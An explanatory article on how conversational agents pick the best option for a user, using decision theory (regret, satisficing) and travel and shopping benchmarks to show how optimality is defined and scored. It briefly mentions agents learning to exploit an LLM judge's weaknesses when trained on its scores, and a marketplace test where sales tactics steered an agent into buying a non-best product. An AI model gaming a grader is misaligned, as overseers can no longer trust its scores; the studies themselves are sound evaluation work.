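# Learning and maximising a user's preferences: how conversational agents choose among acceptable options

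## What separates an acceptable answer from the best one?

A conversational agent is a language model that acts for a user by holding a conversation and calling tools, which are programs, such as a hotel search, that return data. People use these agents to book travel, buy goods and arrange meetings. Most of these tasks have many acceptable options. Dozens of hotels may fit a traveller's budget and location, but the traveller will like some better than others, so an agent can meet every stated requirement and still return a poor choice.

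Preference optimisation here means picking the option that one particular user would rank highest. Machine-learning researchers also use the term for a family of training techniques, such as direct preference optimisation, which adjust a model's weights towards the answers people preferred in side-by-side comparisons. Those techniques change how a model answers everyone, but finding the right hotel for one person is a separate task that the agent starts afresh in each conversation.

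### The Death Valley task

*COMPASS* (Qin, Bai and colleagues, 2025), a set of travel-planning tests, includes a solo hiker who wants to stay near Death Valley National Park for any six nights in August 2025. The hiker will pay at most $1,400 for the whole stay and wants the cheapest place that meets the requirements. The hiker reveals only later in the conversation that the hotel must be within 40 km of the park and have air conditioning.

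The agent searches a database of real Booking.com listings and has to recommend a package, which is a particular room at a particular hotel on particular nights. August has 25 seven-day windows, so a single room can appear in many packages at different prices. Fifty-one packages meet every requirement. The cheapest is The Ranch at Death Valley from 24 to 30 August, at $177.10 a night, or $1,062.60 in total.

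Each of the hiker's requirements is a hard constraint, a condition that an option must meet to be acceptable. The 51 packages that meet all of them are the feasible options, and together they form the feasible set. Price is also the objective, the quantity that the user wants the agent to maximise or minimise.

A utility function is a rule that gives each option a number, higher for options the user prefers. For the hiker, this number can be minus the total price. The optimum is the feasible option with the highest utility, here the $1,062.60 stay. Regret is the utility a user loses when the agent picks something else. A package at $1,390 satisfies every requirement and has a regret of $327.40. The $1,400 budget caps the regret of any feasible package at $337.40, but paying the full $1,400 would still mean spending almost a third more than necessary.

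The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* treats preference as a comparison between options, and enough comparisons produce an ordering. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* explains that a person who knows everything relevant and faces no risk needs only that ordering to choose, a case economists call ordinal utility theory. Calculating regret requires more than an ordering because regret measures how far apart two options are. Prices in dollars supply those distances. A hiker who cared most about the view from the window could probably rank the rooms, but would struggle to put a figure on the difference between them.

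Qin and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5, play the hiker. Its hidden instructions list the requirements, the objective and a manner of speaking, and control when it reveals each late requirement. The simulated hiker may object if a package breaks a requirement, but must not comment on how well the package serves the objective. An agent that offers the $1,390 room therefore gets no complaint about the price. Many real travellers would be in much the same position, since they could not tell from one quoted price what the other 50 were.

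Late requirements also affect the search, because a new requirement can remove packages from the feasible set but never add any. The lowest available price therefore stays the same or rises. An agent that settles on the cheapest room before the hiker mentions air conditioning may have to start again.

### When a wish is a constraint and when it is a preference

Breaking a hard constraint rules an option out, while falling short on a preference only makes it less attractive. *U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of planning software, gives the example of cooking for a guest with a gluten sensitivity. The cook must follow a strict rule about gluten, but the choice of spaghetti, linguine or penne is a matter of taste.

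The wording of a shopping request often shows whether the user wants an acceptable product or the best one. In *CAVEAT*, a test that places agents in simulated online marketplaces, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) contrast "a laptop under $1,000" with "the cheapest laptop". A shopper can tell whether a laptop is within the price limit by looking at that laptop alone, but has to compare it with all the others to know whether it is the cheapest.

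One sentence can express both kinds of wish. "Under $1,400, cheaper is better" uses the price to rule out some packages and to rank the rest. The limit excludes a package at $1,401 but allows one at $1,399, although hardly anyone would care about the two dollars. Only the ranking distinguishes between packages from $1,062.60 to $1,399. An agent that registers only the limit has no reason to prefer the Ranch to a room costing $300 more. If it registers only "cheaper is better", it may offer a $1,500 room when it finds nothing cheaper.

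The same attribute can be a hard constraint for one user and a preference for another. In another of Qin and colleagues' tasks, a business traveller has up to $5,500 for five nights at Grand Teton National Park and wants as many as possible of eight features, including a gym, a spa and a hotel within 20 km of the park. Distance, which was a hard constraint for the hiker, is just one of these eight preferences. The best of the 103 feasible packages has six of the features and costs $3,256.15. A cheaper package with five features would be a worse answer, because the traveller's company is paying and spending less than the budget does not make a package better.

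People do not always keep to the labels they choose. Lee and colleagues watched 12 participants use a planning tool with one list for hard rules and another for soft preferences. Five of the 12 moved a preference from the soft list to the hard list after the tool produced a plan that did not satisfy it. The study is small, and these participants may have either discovered how much they cared or found that only the hard list worked.

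People may also be willing to exceed the limits they state. *Explaining the use of attribute cut-off values in decision making* describes an online experiment with simulated shelves of beef steak, in which some shoppers violated their own stated cut-offs. Shoppers who were more involved in the purchase did so less often. A real hiker who names a limit of $1,400 might well pay $1,410 for a much better hotel. The Death Valley task fixes the limit in advance, which makes the answer easy to score, but an agent working for a person has to find out how firm the limit is.

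An agent that treats a constraint as a preference will recommend things the user cannot accept, while one that treats a preference as a constraint will reject good options, sometimes all of them. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a group looking for an apartment when none satisfies both their budget and their commute limit. Further questions about the group's tastes cannot help, because no apartment is left to rank. The agent has to propose changing one of the requirements, and it can do that sensibly only if it knows which ones the group is willing to change.

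### Learning, finding and choosing

The Death Valley task contains three jobs: learning what the user wants, finding what is available, and choosing among the options found. These closely resemble the abilities of the "economic man" of traditional theory. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the social scientist Herbert Simon described this man as someone who knows his surroundings well, has stable and well-organised preferences, and can calculate which course of action ranks highest. Simon thought this picture needed drastic revision even for people. An agent starts out knowing less than a person choosing for himself, because the preferences are someone else's and it has not yet looked up the prices in the database.

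The agent can fail at any one of the jobs while doing the others well. If it never learns that the hiker needs air conditioning, it may search all of August, compare the prices correctly and recommend a room the hiker cannot use. If it learns every requirement but searches only the first week of the month, it will not find the stay that begins on 24 August, and will miss the optimum even if it compares its results perfectly. It may also find the $1,062.60 package but pass it over, because it adds up the nightly prices wrongly or favours a hotel with better reviews although the hiker asked only about cost.

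The final answer does not always show why an agent missed the best option, since a narrow search and a careless comparison can both end with the same $1,250 room. A researcher has to check the tool calls to see whether any search returned the cheaper package. The cause affects how to fix the agent, because more or better searches will help only if it had not already found that package.

In a real conversation, the jobs also affect one another. A late requirement can leave a finished search incomplete, and a search can make a question unnecessary. For example, if every hotel within 40 km has air conditioning, the agent doesn't need to ask whether the user wants it.

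### Satisficing

Simon's alternative to economic man was a chooser who stops searching once an option is good enough. In one of his examples, an owner selling a house regards $15,000 as an acceptable price and takes the first offer that meets it. Simon acknowledged the objection that $16,000 and $25,000 are both satisfactory, yet a rational seller would prefer $25,000. He replied, among other things, that offers may arrive one at a time, so the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. Simon called the threshold an aspiration level, and suggested that it rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce. This way of choosing is called satisficing, which Simon (1978) defined in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, as ending the search at the first option that meets the aspiration level.

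Satisficing differs from maximising in its target as well as in the effort it takes. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) distinguishes a maximiser, which aims at the single best option, from a satisficer, which aims at a range of acceptable outcomes and behaves differently once it has reached that range. If an agent takes the hiker's budget as its aspiration level, it is finished as soon as it finds an air-conditioned room near the park for $1,390.

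The house seller's reason for settling does not apply to that agent, because the packages are all in one database and remain available while the agent compares them. The hiker also asked for the cheapest. Simon's more general reason for satisficing still applies to some extent, since searching and calculating take effort and the agent cannot know beforehand whether one more search will find a better package. Simon also pointed out that a demand for "at least this much" is one more constraint, and that a chooser who can set it at a reasonable level may do nearly as well as one who optimises. With a threshold of $1,100 instead of $1,400, the agent could take the first qualifying package with a regret of at most $37.40. But nobody knows that $1,100 is a reasonable threshold before seeing the prices.

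Taking the first satisfactory option also makes the result depend on the order in which options appear, and Simon conceded that he had no theory to predict that order. In an online shop, the seller usually sets the order. Li and colleagues tested this in the largest of the *CAVEAT* marketplaces, which has 2,112 products on 88 pages of results. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, set to high reasoning effort, bought the best product in 90% of attempts when the marketplace did nothing to steer it. With sponsored placement, biased ranking and other sales tactics switched on, it bought the best product in none of 50 attempts. Each time, it stopped on the first page and bought a product that met the user's requirements.

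## Why do many agent tests check only the requirements, and what do they miss?

Many tests of agents check only whether the user's requirements were met. Such a test would have passed GPT-5.6 Sol in all 50 attempts in which sales tactics kept it from choosing the best product. Two of the most influential tests of this kind, both from 2024, cover travel planning and customer service. They grade agents quite differently, but neither can measure how well an agent chooses among acceptable options.

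### Passing any plan that breaks no rule

*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,225 requests for trips of three, five or seven days. Each request gives a budget, and the harder ones add constraints such as a type of cuisine, a room that allows pets, or no flights. The agent searches databases with almost four million records and then writes an itinerary.

The agent must first deliver a plan within 30 steps. GPT-4-Turbo then turns the written plan into a structured list of transport, meals, attractions and rooms. A script checks this list against the user's constraints and eight commonsense rules. For example, every place must exist in the database, and no restaurant may appear twice. The main result, the final pass rate, is the share of plans that break none of these constraints or rules.

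The budget in this scheme is only a ceiling, so all 51 of the hiker's packages near Death Valley would pass, and the cheapest would score no better than the most expensive.

Xie and colleagues tightened the budgets by basing each one on the cost of a plan written by a graduate student. This excludes some expensive plans, but the students only had to find a plan that met every rule, so cheaper or better ones may well exist. The researchers also tried a simple program that searched for low costs, though the amount it saved did not affect its score. It met all the user's constraints on 31.8% of the test requests, more than any of the language models, but it broke at least one commonsense rule every time, so its pass rate was zero.

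### Expecting one final result

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents for an online shop and an airline. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has to follow the company's policy while using tools that change orders or bookings in a database. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with one expected state and checks that the agent's messages contain any figures the customer asked for. The agent scores 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise.

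This method works only for tasks with one right ending. If the customer's instructions did not name a payment method, the simulated customer might choose a different card each time, and the final records would differ. Yao and colleagues therefore rewrote the instructions until they could find no ambiguity. They ran every shop task at least 40 times with GPT-4-Turbo and inspected the tasks that had few or no successes.

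In most cases the customer's instructions already settle the choice, and the agent only has to carry it out. Some tasks do require the agent to find the best option. One customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per order, and Davis prefers whichever saves more money. The return saves $54.04 and the exchange saves $41.64, so the agent must process the return and tell Davis both amounts.

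An agent that made the exchange instead would have followed the policy but cost Davis $12.40. It would score zero, just like an agent that returned the wrong item. A zero can therefore mean a broken rule, a misunderstood request or a slightly worse choice. TravelPlanner's pass rate has the opposite fault: a barely acceptable plan counts as a complete success.

The first scores were low. GPT-4-Turbo passed 0.6% of the TravelPlanner requests in 2024, and 4.4% when the researchers supplied the travel information in advance. GPT-4o did best on τ-bench, completing 61.2% of the shop tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks.

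Those models are long out of date, and newer ones do far better at similar work. *TripScore* (Qu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) also supplies the travel information in advance. In a later version of the paper, 82% of GPT-5.4's plans for simple requests passed the format checks, which include a check for invented places. Of those, 92% also passed the commonsense checks, so about 76% of all the plans passed both. Neither set of checks includes a strict budget, so the 76% is not directly comparable with the 4.4%.

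Current τ-bench scores need careful interpretation. Researchers have revised the test since its release, but *J-tau* (2026), which adapts it to Japanese, reports that some tasks are still impossible to solve and others still have more than one acceptable result. An agent can make an acceptable choice on one of these others and still fail. *J-tau* also finds that the usual way of combining the scores overestimates some models.

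### Reasons to check only the requirements

A program can quickly compare a price with a budget and get the same answer every time. Yao and colleagues worked slowly and carefully on the tasks so that they would not need human judges for every conversation afterwards.

Preferences are much harder to grade because people disagree about them. Qu and colleagues showed travel professionals 1,468 pairs of feasible itineraries and asked which itinerary in each pair was better. Three professionals judged each pair. Any two agreed about 72% of the time, and all three agreed on 59% of the pairs. A test that marked one itinerary in each pair as correct would therefore often contradict a professional's judgment. *TP-RAG* (2025) treats travel planning as having no single best answer for much the same reason, and expresses doubt that annotators can reliably write an ideal plan.

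This is a good reason not to invent a preference for the user. It is much weaker when the user has stated one, because finding the cheapest of the hiker's 51 packages doesn't require a panel of experts.

Agents also still struggle to produce feasible plans in long conversations. *TRIP-Bench* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) simulates travellers who revise their requests over up to 15 turns, which can take an agent more than 150 tool calls. GPT-5.2, the best model tested, met every rule and request in 18.5% of the tasks, or 45% under a looser standard that allowed two planning lapses and one unmet request. It never produced a fully correct plan in the group of tasks where the traveller asks for something impossible and later withdraws the request.

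Shen and colleagues published these results in February 2026, and OpenAI has released stronger models since. The difficulty they describe is still a reason to test feasibility first, since a well-planned trip is of little use if the hotel has no room. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025) introduces a test called TravelBench, which includes a separate set of requests that no agent can fulfil, to see whether agents recognise them. The models tested performed very unevenly across these impossible requests, fully specified requests and requests that called for further questions.

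A test that checks feasibility first can still go on to measure how well the agent chooses among the feasible options. Shen and colleagues required their tasks to have at least four times as many options that satisfied the constraints as days in the trip, and in some tasks ten times as many. But as long as a plan follows the rules, neither of their scores depends on which of these options the agent picks.

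Real requests may leave even more open. Qu and colleagues examined over 300,000 requests to a travel-planning service and found that only 22.4% of users ticked boxes in the detailed list of preferences. Another 39.3% gave just a destination and a length of stay, and the rest wrote a request in their own words. When a user asks only for four days in Rome, almost any sensible itinerary meets the requirements, so a test of requirements measures very little.

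### Whose preferences does a quality score use?

*TripCraft* (Chaudhuri, Purkar and colleagues, 2025) added five graded scores to the usual pass-or-fail checks. They cover mealtimes, visit lengths, distance from public transport, the order of stops, and how well the trip suits the traveller's persona, a short profile of things like spending habits and favourite surroundings. The researchers derived the settings for these scores from plans written by 25 graduate students.

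The students' habits therefore became the standard. On three-day trips, their breakfasts lasted 54 minutes on average, so a two-hour breakfast loses marks even if the traveller loves long breakfasts. The score for the order of stops compares the agent's list for each day with a student's list:

ordering score = 1 − (edits needed to turn one list into the other ÷ length of the longer list)

Suppose the student's day runs hotel, museum, restaurant, park, hotel. An agent that plans the same loop in reverse covers the same distance, but two of the five entries differ, so it scores 1 − 2/5, or 0.6. An agent that found a better route than the student's would also lose marks.

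The traveller's own tastes enter mainly through the persona score, which measures how similar the words in the profile are to the names of the places in the plan. A hotel with "luxury" in its name can therefore score well for a luxury traveller, whatever its rooms are like. Chaudhuri and colleagues tested GPT-4o with and without a description of the timings that score well. On seven-day trips, the description raised the meal score from 0.61 to 0.80 but the persona score only from 0.50 to 0.51, so the model matched the students' timetable better with almost no gain for the particular traveller. On three-day trips, adding the description lowered the share of plans that passed every rule from 3.47% to 1.74%.

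Qu and colleagues combined everything into a single score, and used the professionals' choices to decide how much each part should count. For a feasible itinerary, the formula is:

score = 2 + (*a* × general quality) + (*b* × fit with the user's preferences)

General quality covers features such as sensible pacing and grouping nearby attractions. Both general quality and preference fit run from 0 to 1. The researchers tried many weights and kept those that best reproduced the professionals' choices. For simple requests, the weight on general quality, *a*, was 1.0, and the weight on preference fit, *b*, was only 0.1. An itinerary with a general quality of 0.9 that ignores every preference therefore scores 2.9, while one with a general quality of 0.75 that satisfies every preference scores 2.85.

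The weight may be low partly because the researchers assigned these users preferences from a fixed list. The users themselves had given only a destination and a length of stay. For users who wrote their own requests, *b* was 1.4, so fulfilling the request counted for more than general quality.

In both cases the weights reflect what professionals would choose for a stranger, which seems to be a useful guide to what travellers like on average. When the researchers trained a model on the part of the score that a program can calculate and deployed it, users accepted 16.1% of its plans, compared with 7.35% for the previous model. But an average can be wrong for an individual traveller, such as someone who wants to spend three days in the same museum.

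*TravelEval* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses 22 measures in six groups: accuracy, compliance with requirements, use of time, geography, cost and utility. In the paper's example, two itineraries both meet the strict requirements, but one wastes far more time and distance on a badly organised route, a difference these measures would show.

Much of the standard comes from other travellers. An attraction's basic value depends on its ratings on review sites such as Dianping. The value rises if the user likes that type of attraction, and drops to zero if the user has ruled it out. The user chooses a travel style, and the expected number of attractions per day for that style comes from travel diaries posted online, with a median of two for slow travel and six for the most hurried style.

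Six groups of measures also do not determine which plan is best overall. Chen and colleagues wrote two planning programs for comparison. One kept to the budget in 92% of its plans. The other did so in 63% but scored higher on utility, so the better program for a traveller depends on how much that traveller minds overspending.

### Can another language model judge the plan?

Many researchers give part of the grading to a second language model, known as a judge. A judge can assess requests that no one has written a rule for, such as a Harry Potter trail, and estimate things that are awkward to calculate. *Trip+* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to simulate the traveller's experience of the whole trip, including how tired the traveller gets. The study found a consistent gap in the quality of that experience across 18 models. The traveller's preferences in this test are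 the simulator's interpretation of a written profile.

*Beyond Itinerary Planning* reports that its judge gave consistent scores when the researchers repeated the grading. Consistency is necessary, but a judge could be consistently wrong. An agent trained on a judge's scores may also learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses instead of planning better trips, so Qu and colleagues left the judge out of their training.

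A more basic objection is that a judge can tell a reasonable plan from a poor one but cannot tell whether a better plan existed. Even that may overstate what a judge can do when all the plans are acceptable. Qu and colleagues gave five language models pairs of feasible itineraries and compared their choices with the professionals'. The models agreed with the majority of professionals on 54% to 60% of the pairs, while guessing would have given about 50%.

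The models also often gave both itineraries the same mark when they rated each one separately. The published accuracy figures imply that Claude Opus 4.6 did so for about 30% of the pairs in which most professionals had a favourite. No judge could have matched the professionals perfectly, because they disagreed among themselves. Even so, these results give little reason to trust a judge's ranking of two good plans.

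The second part of the objection is that a judge may lack the information it needs. *TripTailor* (2025) uses a typical scale, on which a judge rates an itinerary from 1 to 5 for how well it fits the user's preferences. A judge that sees only the $1,390 room near Death Valley has no more information than the hiker about what the other packages cost, however capable the judge is. Comparing two plans would help only if one of them happened to include the cheapest package.

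A judge can sometimes see from the plan itself that it could be improved, for example by visiting the same stops in a better order. A careful judge could notice an obvious zigzag, and the route measure in *TravelEval* compares the length of the planned route with the shortest route through the same places, which takes only the plan and a map. But neither method will reveal a cheaper hotel, or a cheaper week, that the agent left out.

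Giving the judge access to the hotel database would remove this limitation, but the judge would then have to search for the best package itself and could miss it, as the agent did. If the test's designers find the cheapest package beforehand, they hardly need a judge for the hiker's request, because a program can subtract that package's price from the price of the one the agent chose.

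## How is a request for the best option defined and scored?

Subtracting one price from another works for the hiker because the price already measures what the hiker cares about. For other requests, a test's designers must first define "better" precisely enough for a program to calculate it.

### The request as a formula

Researchers usually write the task in the standard form of mathematical optimisation:

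maximise *u*(*x*) over all *x* in *F*

The letter *x* stands for one option, *F* for the feasible set and *u* for the utility function.

For the hiker near Death Valley, *F* contains the 51 feasible packages. The utility *u*(*x*) can be minus the total price, as before, or the money left over from the $1,400 budget. Both rank the packages the same way, so the agent should recommend the same package with either. But the Ranch's utility is −1,062.60 under the first definition and 337.40 under the second, so the choice of definition affects any score that divides one utility by another.

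### What the utility function counts

In 154 of the 281 travel tasks that Qin and colleagues wrote, the user wants to maximise or minimise one quantity, usually the price. Some users instead ask for the highest review score, the most reviews or the shortest distance. A single quantity is easy to check, but it leaves out everything else about the options. If a much nicer room near Death Valley cost one dollar more than the Ranch, the Ranch would still be the only right answer.

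In the other 127 tasks the user has a wish list, and the utility is the share of the wishes that an option fulfils:

*u*(*x*) = features that *x* has ÷ features on the list

The best hotel for the business traveller at Grand Teton has six of the eight features, so its utility is 0.75. Every feature counts equally, and a fridge in the room is therefore worth as much as a gym. Suppose a gym matters three times as much to the traveller as any other feature, and the six-feature hotel has no gym. A hotel with a gym and four other features would then be better, by seven points to six, but the plain count ranks it lower.

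Some features also have a cut-off. For example, the traveller wants a review score of at least 8.5, so a hotel with 8.4 earns nothing for that feature, and one with 9.5 earns the same as one with 8.5.

*GroupTravelBench* (2026) tests agents on planning trips for several people at once. A plan gains points for including things a traveller wants and loses points for including things the traveller wants to avoid, with two points for a strong preference and one for a weak preference. This is more realistic than a plain count, but the designers still had to choose the two-to-one ratio.

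A plain count can also give too much influence to the topic with the most rules. If a traveller's profile implied eight rules about one topic and two about another, the first would carry four times the weight of the second. In *Trip+*, Chen and colleagues avoid this by averaging the scores within each of four families of preferences, then averaging the four results. Each family then counts equally, even if the traveller cares about some more than others.

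Designers who want to represent unequal priorities can use a weighted sum. Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026), in *Let's Have a Conversation*, simulated parents, principals and officials choosing new start times for ten schools in San Francisco. Each school can start at 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30, and each simulated person rates a schedule like this:

*u* = (*w*₁ × own school's time) + (*w*₂ × student load) + (*w*₃ × stability)

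The three weights add up to 1 and differ from person to person. The school's start time scores 1 if it is the person's favourite, 0.5 if it is 8:40, and 0 if it is at the other end of the range. Student load scores 1 if the largest group of students starting together is within the person's limit, and 0 otherwise. Stability scores 1 if the average change from the current start times is within another limit, and 0 otherwise.

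For example, a parent might have weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. A schedule with the parent's favourite start time and little overall change, but too many students starting together, scores 0.8. A schedule that stays within both limits but starts the school at 8:40 scores 0.75, so the parent prefers the first schedule.

Drossman and colleagues used limits to represent people who think in terms of acceptable levels, much like Simon's satisficers. A drawback is that the score ignores differences between options on the same side of a limit. If the parent's limit is 2,100 students starting together, a schedule with 2,101 scores zero for student load, the same as a schedule with all 5,857.

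*DynaDrive-Bench* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses a weighted sum. It tests agents that manage a user's day of errands by car, and converts the whole day into equivalent minutes of driving. The best day is the one with the lowest total. A minute of walking or queueing counts as two minutes of driving, a minute of waiting at the door after arriving early as 1.5, and a minute of lateness as 2.4. In Chinese cities 50 yuan counts as an hour, so a parking fee of 10 yuan adds 12 minutes.

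This formula reflects small differences, but it treats the thirtieth minute of lateness as no worse than the first. The weights come from research on travellers in general, which left the designers some choice. Hu and colleagues use the conventional factor of two for walking and waiting, although the average across 606 studies is 1.6 to 1.7. A user who enjoys walking would want a much lower factor for walking.

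### Finding the best option

Once the designers have chosen *u*, they have to find the optimum. If they overlook a better option, an agent that finds it may lose marks for a correct answer.

The most direct method is to list every option. Qin and colleagues' program turns "any seven days in August" into a list of dates and looks up every available room for each. It works out how many rooms the party needs, multiplies that by the nightly price and the number of nights to get the total price, and discards any package that breaks a constraint. It then calculates *u* for each remaining package and keeps the one with the highest value.

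This method cannot miss anything in the database, but the list grows quickly when a trip has several parts, because each hotel can go with many flights. One task, which combines a hotel, flights and a guided tour at Arches National Park, has 19,589 feasible packages.

An exact algorithm also guarantees the optimum but does not have to examine every combination. *AlgoWorlds* (Xu, Wang and Meng, 2026) uses a different exact algorithm for each of ten kinds of problem. In one example, a dispatcher has to assign 14 jobs to five vehicles as cheaply as possible without overloading any of them. If every vehicle can take every job, there are 5¹⁴ (about 6.1 billion) possible assignments before the capacity limits rule some out.

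The algorithm uses dynamic programming. It takes the jobs in order and stores only the cheapest way to reach each combination of vehicle loads. Two partial plans that leave the vehicles equally full can be completed in the same ways, so the algorithm can drop the more expensive one. It solved this example in 45,799 basic operations.

Because a sound algorithm can still be programmed incorrectly, Xu and colleagues solved all 120 of their problems again with separately written programs and got the same single optimum each time.

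A solver is a program that finds the optimum of any problem written in a suitable mathematical form, so designers don't need a new algorithm for each kind of problem. *ConstraintBench* (Tso, Schmittou and colleagues, 2026) used a commercial solver, Gurobi, on 200 business problems, such as scheduling shifts and routing vehicles. Gurobi divides the possible solutions into groups and calculates a bound on how good any solution in a group could be. It discards a group if the bound is no better than the best solution found so far. When no groups are left, Gurobi has proved that no feasible solution is better than the best one it found.

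Tso and colleagues left out problems for which Gurobi could not finish the proof within a time limit, so their test excludes the problems hardest for the solver. The proof also covers only the equations, so if they misstate the request, the solver will find the exact optimum of the wrong problem. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) also tests agents with a solver, but uses it to calculate how much regret a missing fact can cause.

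When conditions change during a task, the designers must also decide how much information to give the ideal planner. Hu and colleagues compare each agent with a program that is given the day's traffic and accidents in advance. The program considers departures only at ten-minute intervals and takes the quickest route on each leg, so its plan is strong but not always the best, and an agent can occasionally beat it. More often the agent does worse, and part of the gap may come from accidents it could not have foreseen.

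*STOCKTAKE* (2026), which tests agents on managing stock from week to week, reduces this problem by using a reference program that gets only the observations the agent has had. The program still has one advantage, because it has the exact probabilities behind the simulation while the agent gets only a description in words.

The word "optimal" may also apply to only part of a decision. In *ComboShoppingBench* (2026), an agent fills a shopping basket and chooses coupons for it. A program then finds the best coupons for that basket, so the agent could choose overpriced goods and still get full marks for the coupons.

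### Scoring a $1,200 package

Suppose an agent offers the Death Valley hiker a package that meets every requirement and costs $1,200. The optimum costs $1,062.60, so the regret is $137.40. The same answer looks quite different under different scores:

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Does it meet every hard constraint? | Yes |
| Exact optimality | Is it as cheap as the cheapest feasible package? | No |
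| Top 5% | Is it among the cheapest 5% of the 51 packages? | Depends on its rank |
| Relative loss | 137.40 ÷ 1,062.60 | 12.9% |
| Utility ÷ best attainable utility | 200 ÷ 337.40, with money left over as the utility | 0.59 |
| Utility against a $1,400 reference | 1 − (137.40 ÷ 337.40) | 0.59 |
| Score that halves with every 10% of extra cost | 100 × 2^(−12.9 ÷ 10) | 41 out of 100 |

The feasibility rate is the share of tasks in a test in which the agent recommends a feasible option, and the exact optimality rate is the share in which it recommends the optimal one. One version of the feasible-optimal gap is the feasibility rate minus the exact optimality rate, which measures how often an agent recommends an acceptable option that isn't the best. Xu and colleagues require an answer to match the optimal value exactly, while Tso and colleagues allow a difference of 0.1%, which would be about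 a dollar in the Death Valley example.

Relative loss is the regret divided by the size of the optimum's value. It is easy to explain to the hiker, who would be paying 12.9% more than necessary. But it depends on what the total includes. If every package also included the same $300 flight, the relative loss would fall to 10.1%, although the agent had made the same mistake.

Tso and colleagues define objective quality as 100% minus the relative loss, which gives the $1,200 package 87.1%. A package that cost the hiker's whole $1,400 budget would still get 68.2%, so even the worst acceptable price scores fairly high on this scale.

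Drossman and colleagues instead divide the utility of the agent's answer by the highest utility available. This works because their utilities are never negative. If the utility were minus the price, the $1,200 package would score −1,200 ÷ −1,062.60, or 1.13, which is higher than the optimum's score of 1. Using the money left over from the budget as the utility works better here, and gives the package a score of 0.59.

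An average score on this scale should be compared with a baseline. In the school test, the default schedule averaged 0.56 across the simulated people before any conversation, even though it was a best possible schedule for only 8.3% of them. An agent that averaged 0.60 would therefore have improved very little on the default.

Xu and colleagues set the zero point with a reference option, which is a feasible decision that they know is not the best:

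score = 1 − (regret of the answer ÷ regret of the reference option)

Any answer no better than the reference gets zero. With an imaginary $1,400 package as the reference, the $1,200 package again gets 0.59, because the zero point is the same as before. Adding a $300 flight to every package or converting the prices to euros would not change this score.

The weakness of this score is that it depends on the choice of reference. With a $1,250 package as the reference, the same answer scores only 0.27. *STOCKTAKE* uses a similar formula, in which a simple stock-ordering rule scores zero, but it allows negative scores. This separates agents that do slightly worse than the rule from those that do much worse.

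Hu and colleagues score a completed day 100 if it costs no more than their reference plan, and halve the score for every 10% of extra cost. They acknowledge that this is strict, since most people in route-choice experiments changed route only when they could gain at least 30%. In November 2026 GPT-6 Sol averaged 51 on this test, although it completed 143 of the 144 days and its median completed day cost 11% more than the reference.

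### Ranks and ties

Qin and colleagues score answers by rank instead of distance. An answer succeeds if it is in the top 5% of the feasible set, or the top 10% under a looser standard. The $1,200 package passes if it is the second cheapest of the 51 and fails if it is the tenth. Because the size of the price difference does not matter, even a $1,390 package would pass if it were the second cheapest.

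Five percent of 51 is 2.55, so only two or three packages qualify, depending on the rounding, while about 979 of the 19,589 packages for Arches qualify. A random choice from the feasible set would succeed about one time in 20 in both tasks, which is one reason to treat the two thresholds as equal. But the number of options doesn't show how much they differ, and the 979th package for Arches could be almost as good as the best or far worse.

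Ties make the cut-off harder to apply. The travellers to Arches list seven features, and the best package has five of them. Since every package has between zero and five of the seven, only six different utilities are possible for 19,589 packages, and at least 3,265 packages must have the same utility.

"Top 5%" is ambiguous when packages tie at the cutoff. Suppose 500 packages have five features and 4,000 have four, so the cutoff at 979th place falls among the packages with four. A scoring program could accept all 4,000, in which case the "top 5%" would cover 23% of the feasible set. It could reject them all, leaving 2.6%. Or it could accept 479 at random and fail an agent that chose one of the other 3,521, which are just as good.

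Qin and colleagues limit the problem by discarding any task in which 20% or more of the feasible options tie for best. In the Arches task, that rule would still allow 3,917 packages to share first place, four times the 979 places available. Xu and colleagues avoid ties by using only problems with a single optimum, though they acknowledge that many real decisions are less tidy. Tso and colleagues compare the answer's value with the optimal value, so any of several equally good solutions can pass.

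The feasible-optimal gap also depends on the cut-off. Qin and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4 through their tasks five times, and the gap averaged 34 percentage points with a top-5% cut-off and 15 with a top-20% cut-off.

### Which answers count towards the average

Tso and colleagues' February 2026 results show how much an average depends on which answers it includes. Without a solver, GPT-5.2-pro gave feasible answers to 65.0% of the 200 business problems. Those answers had an average objective quality of 95.2%, but the average would drop to about 62% if infeasible answers counted as zero. Only 30.5% of all its answers were within 0.1% of the optimum. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average quality, at 96.0%, but gave feasible answers to only 49.0% of the problems.

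Leaving out failures can reverse a ranking, because an agent that fails on difficult tasks is then scored only on its easier ones. Hu and colleagues included a fixed plan that follows the morning's forecast and ignores live traffic. Ranked by average trip time on completed days, this plan came first and GPT-6 Luna fourth. The plan had failed on 31 of the 144 days and GPT-6 Luna on 71. When failed days counted as zero and the score included waiting, lateness and money, the plan fell to sixth and GPT-6 Luna to ninth.

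Some tests also give the agent several chances. Qin and colleagues let an agent recommend up to three hotel packages at once and score its best recommendation. Drossman and colleagues score the best schedule from any point in the conversation. Both rules measure whether the agent found a good option, but a real user might have picked one of the others.

The right score depends on what someone wants to know. The feasibility rate shows whether an agent's bookings are usable, and the regret in dollars or the relative loss shows how much a traveller overpays. The top-5% rate shows how often the agent chooses an option better than nearly all the others, and suits preferences that rank options but have no natural unit. Utility against a reference is more useful for averaging over tasks that measure different things, as long as the references are sensible. Exact optimality is the strictest test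 of searching and calculating, but it treats a $1 mistake the same as a $300 one.

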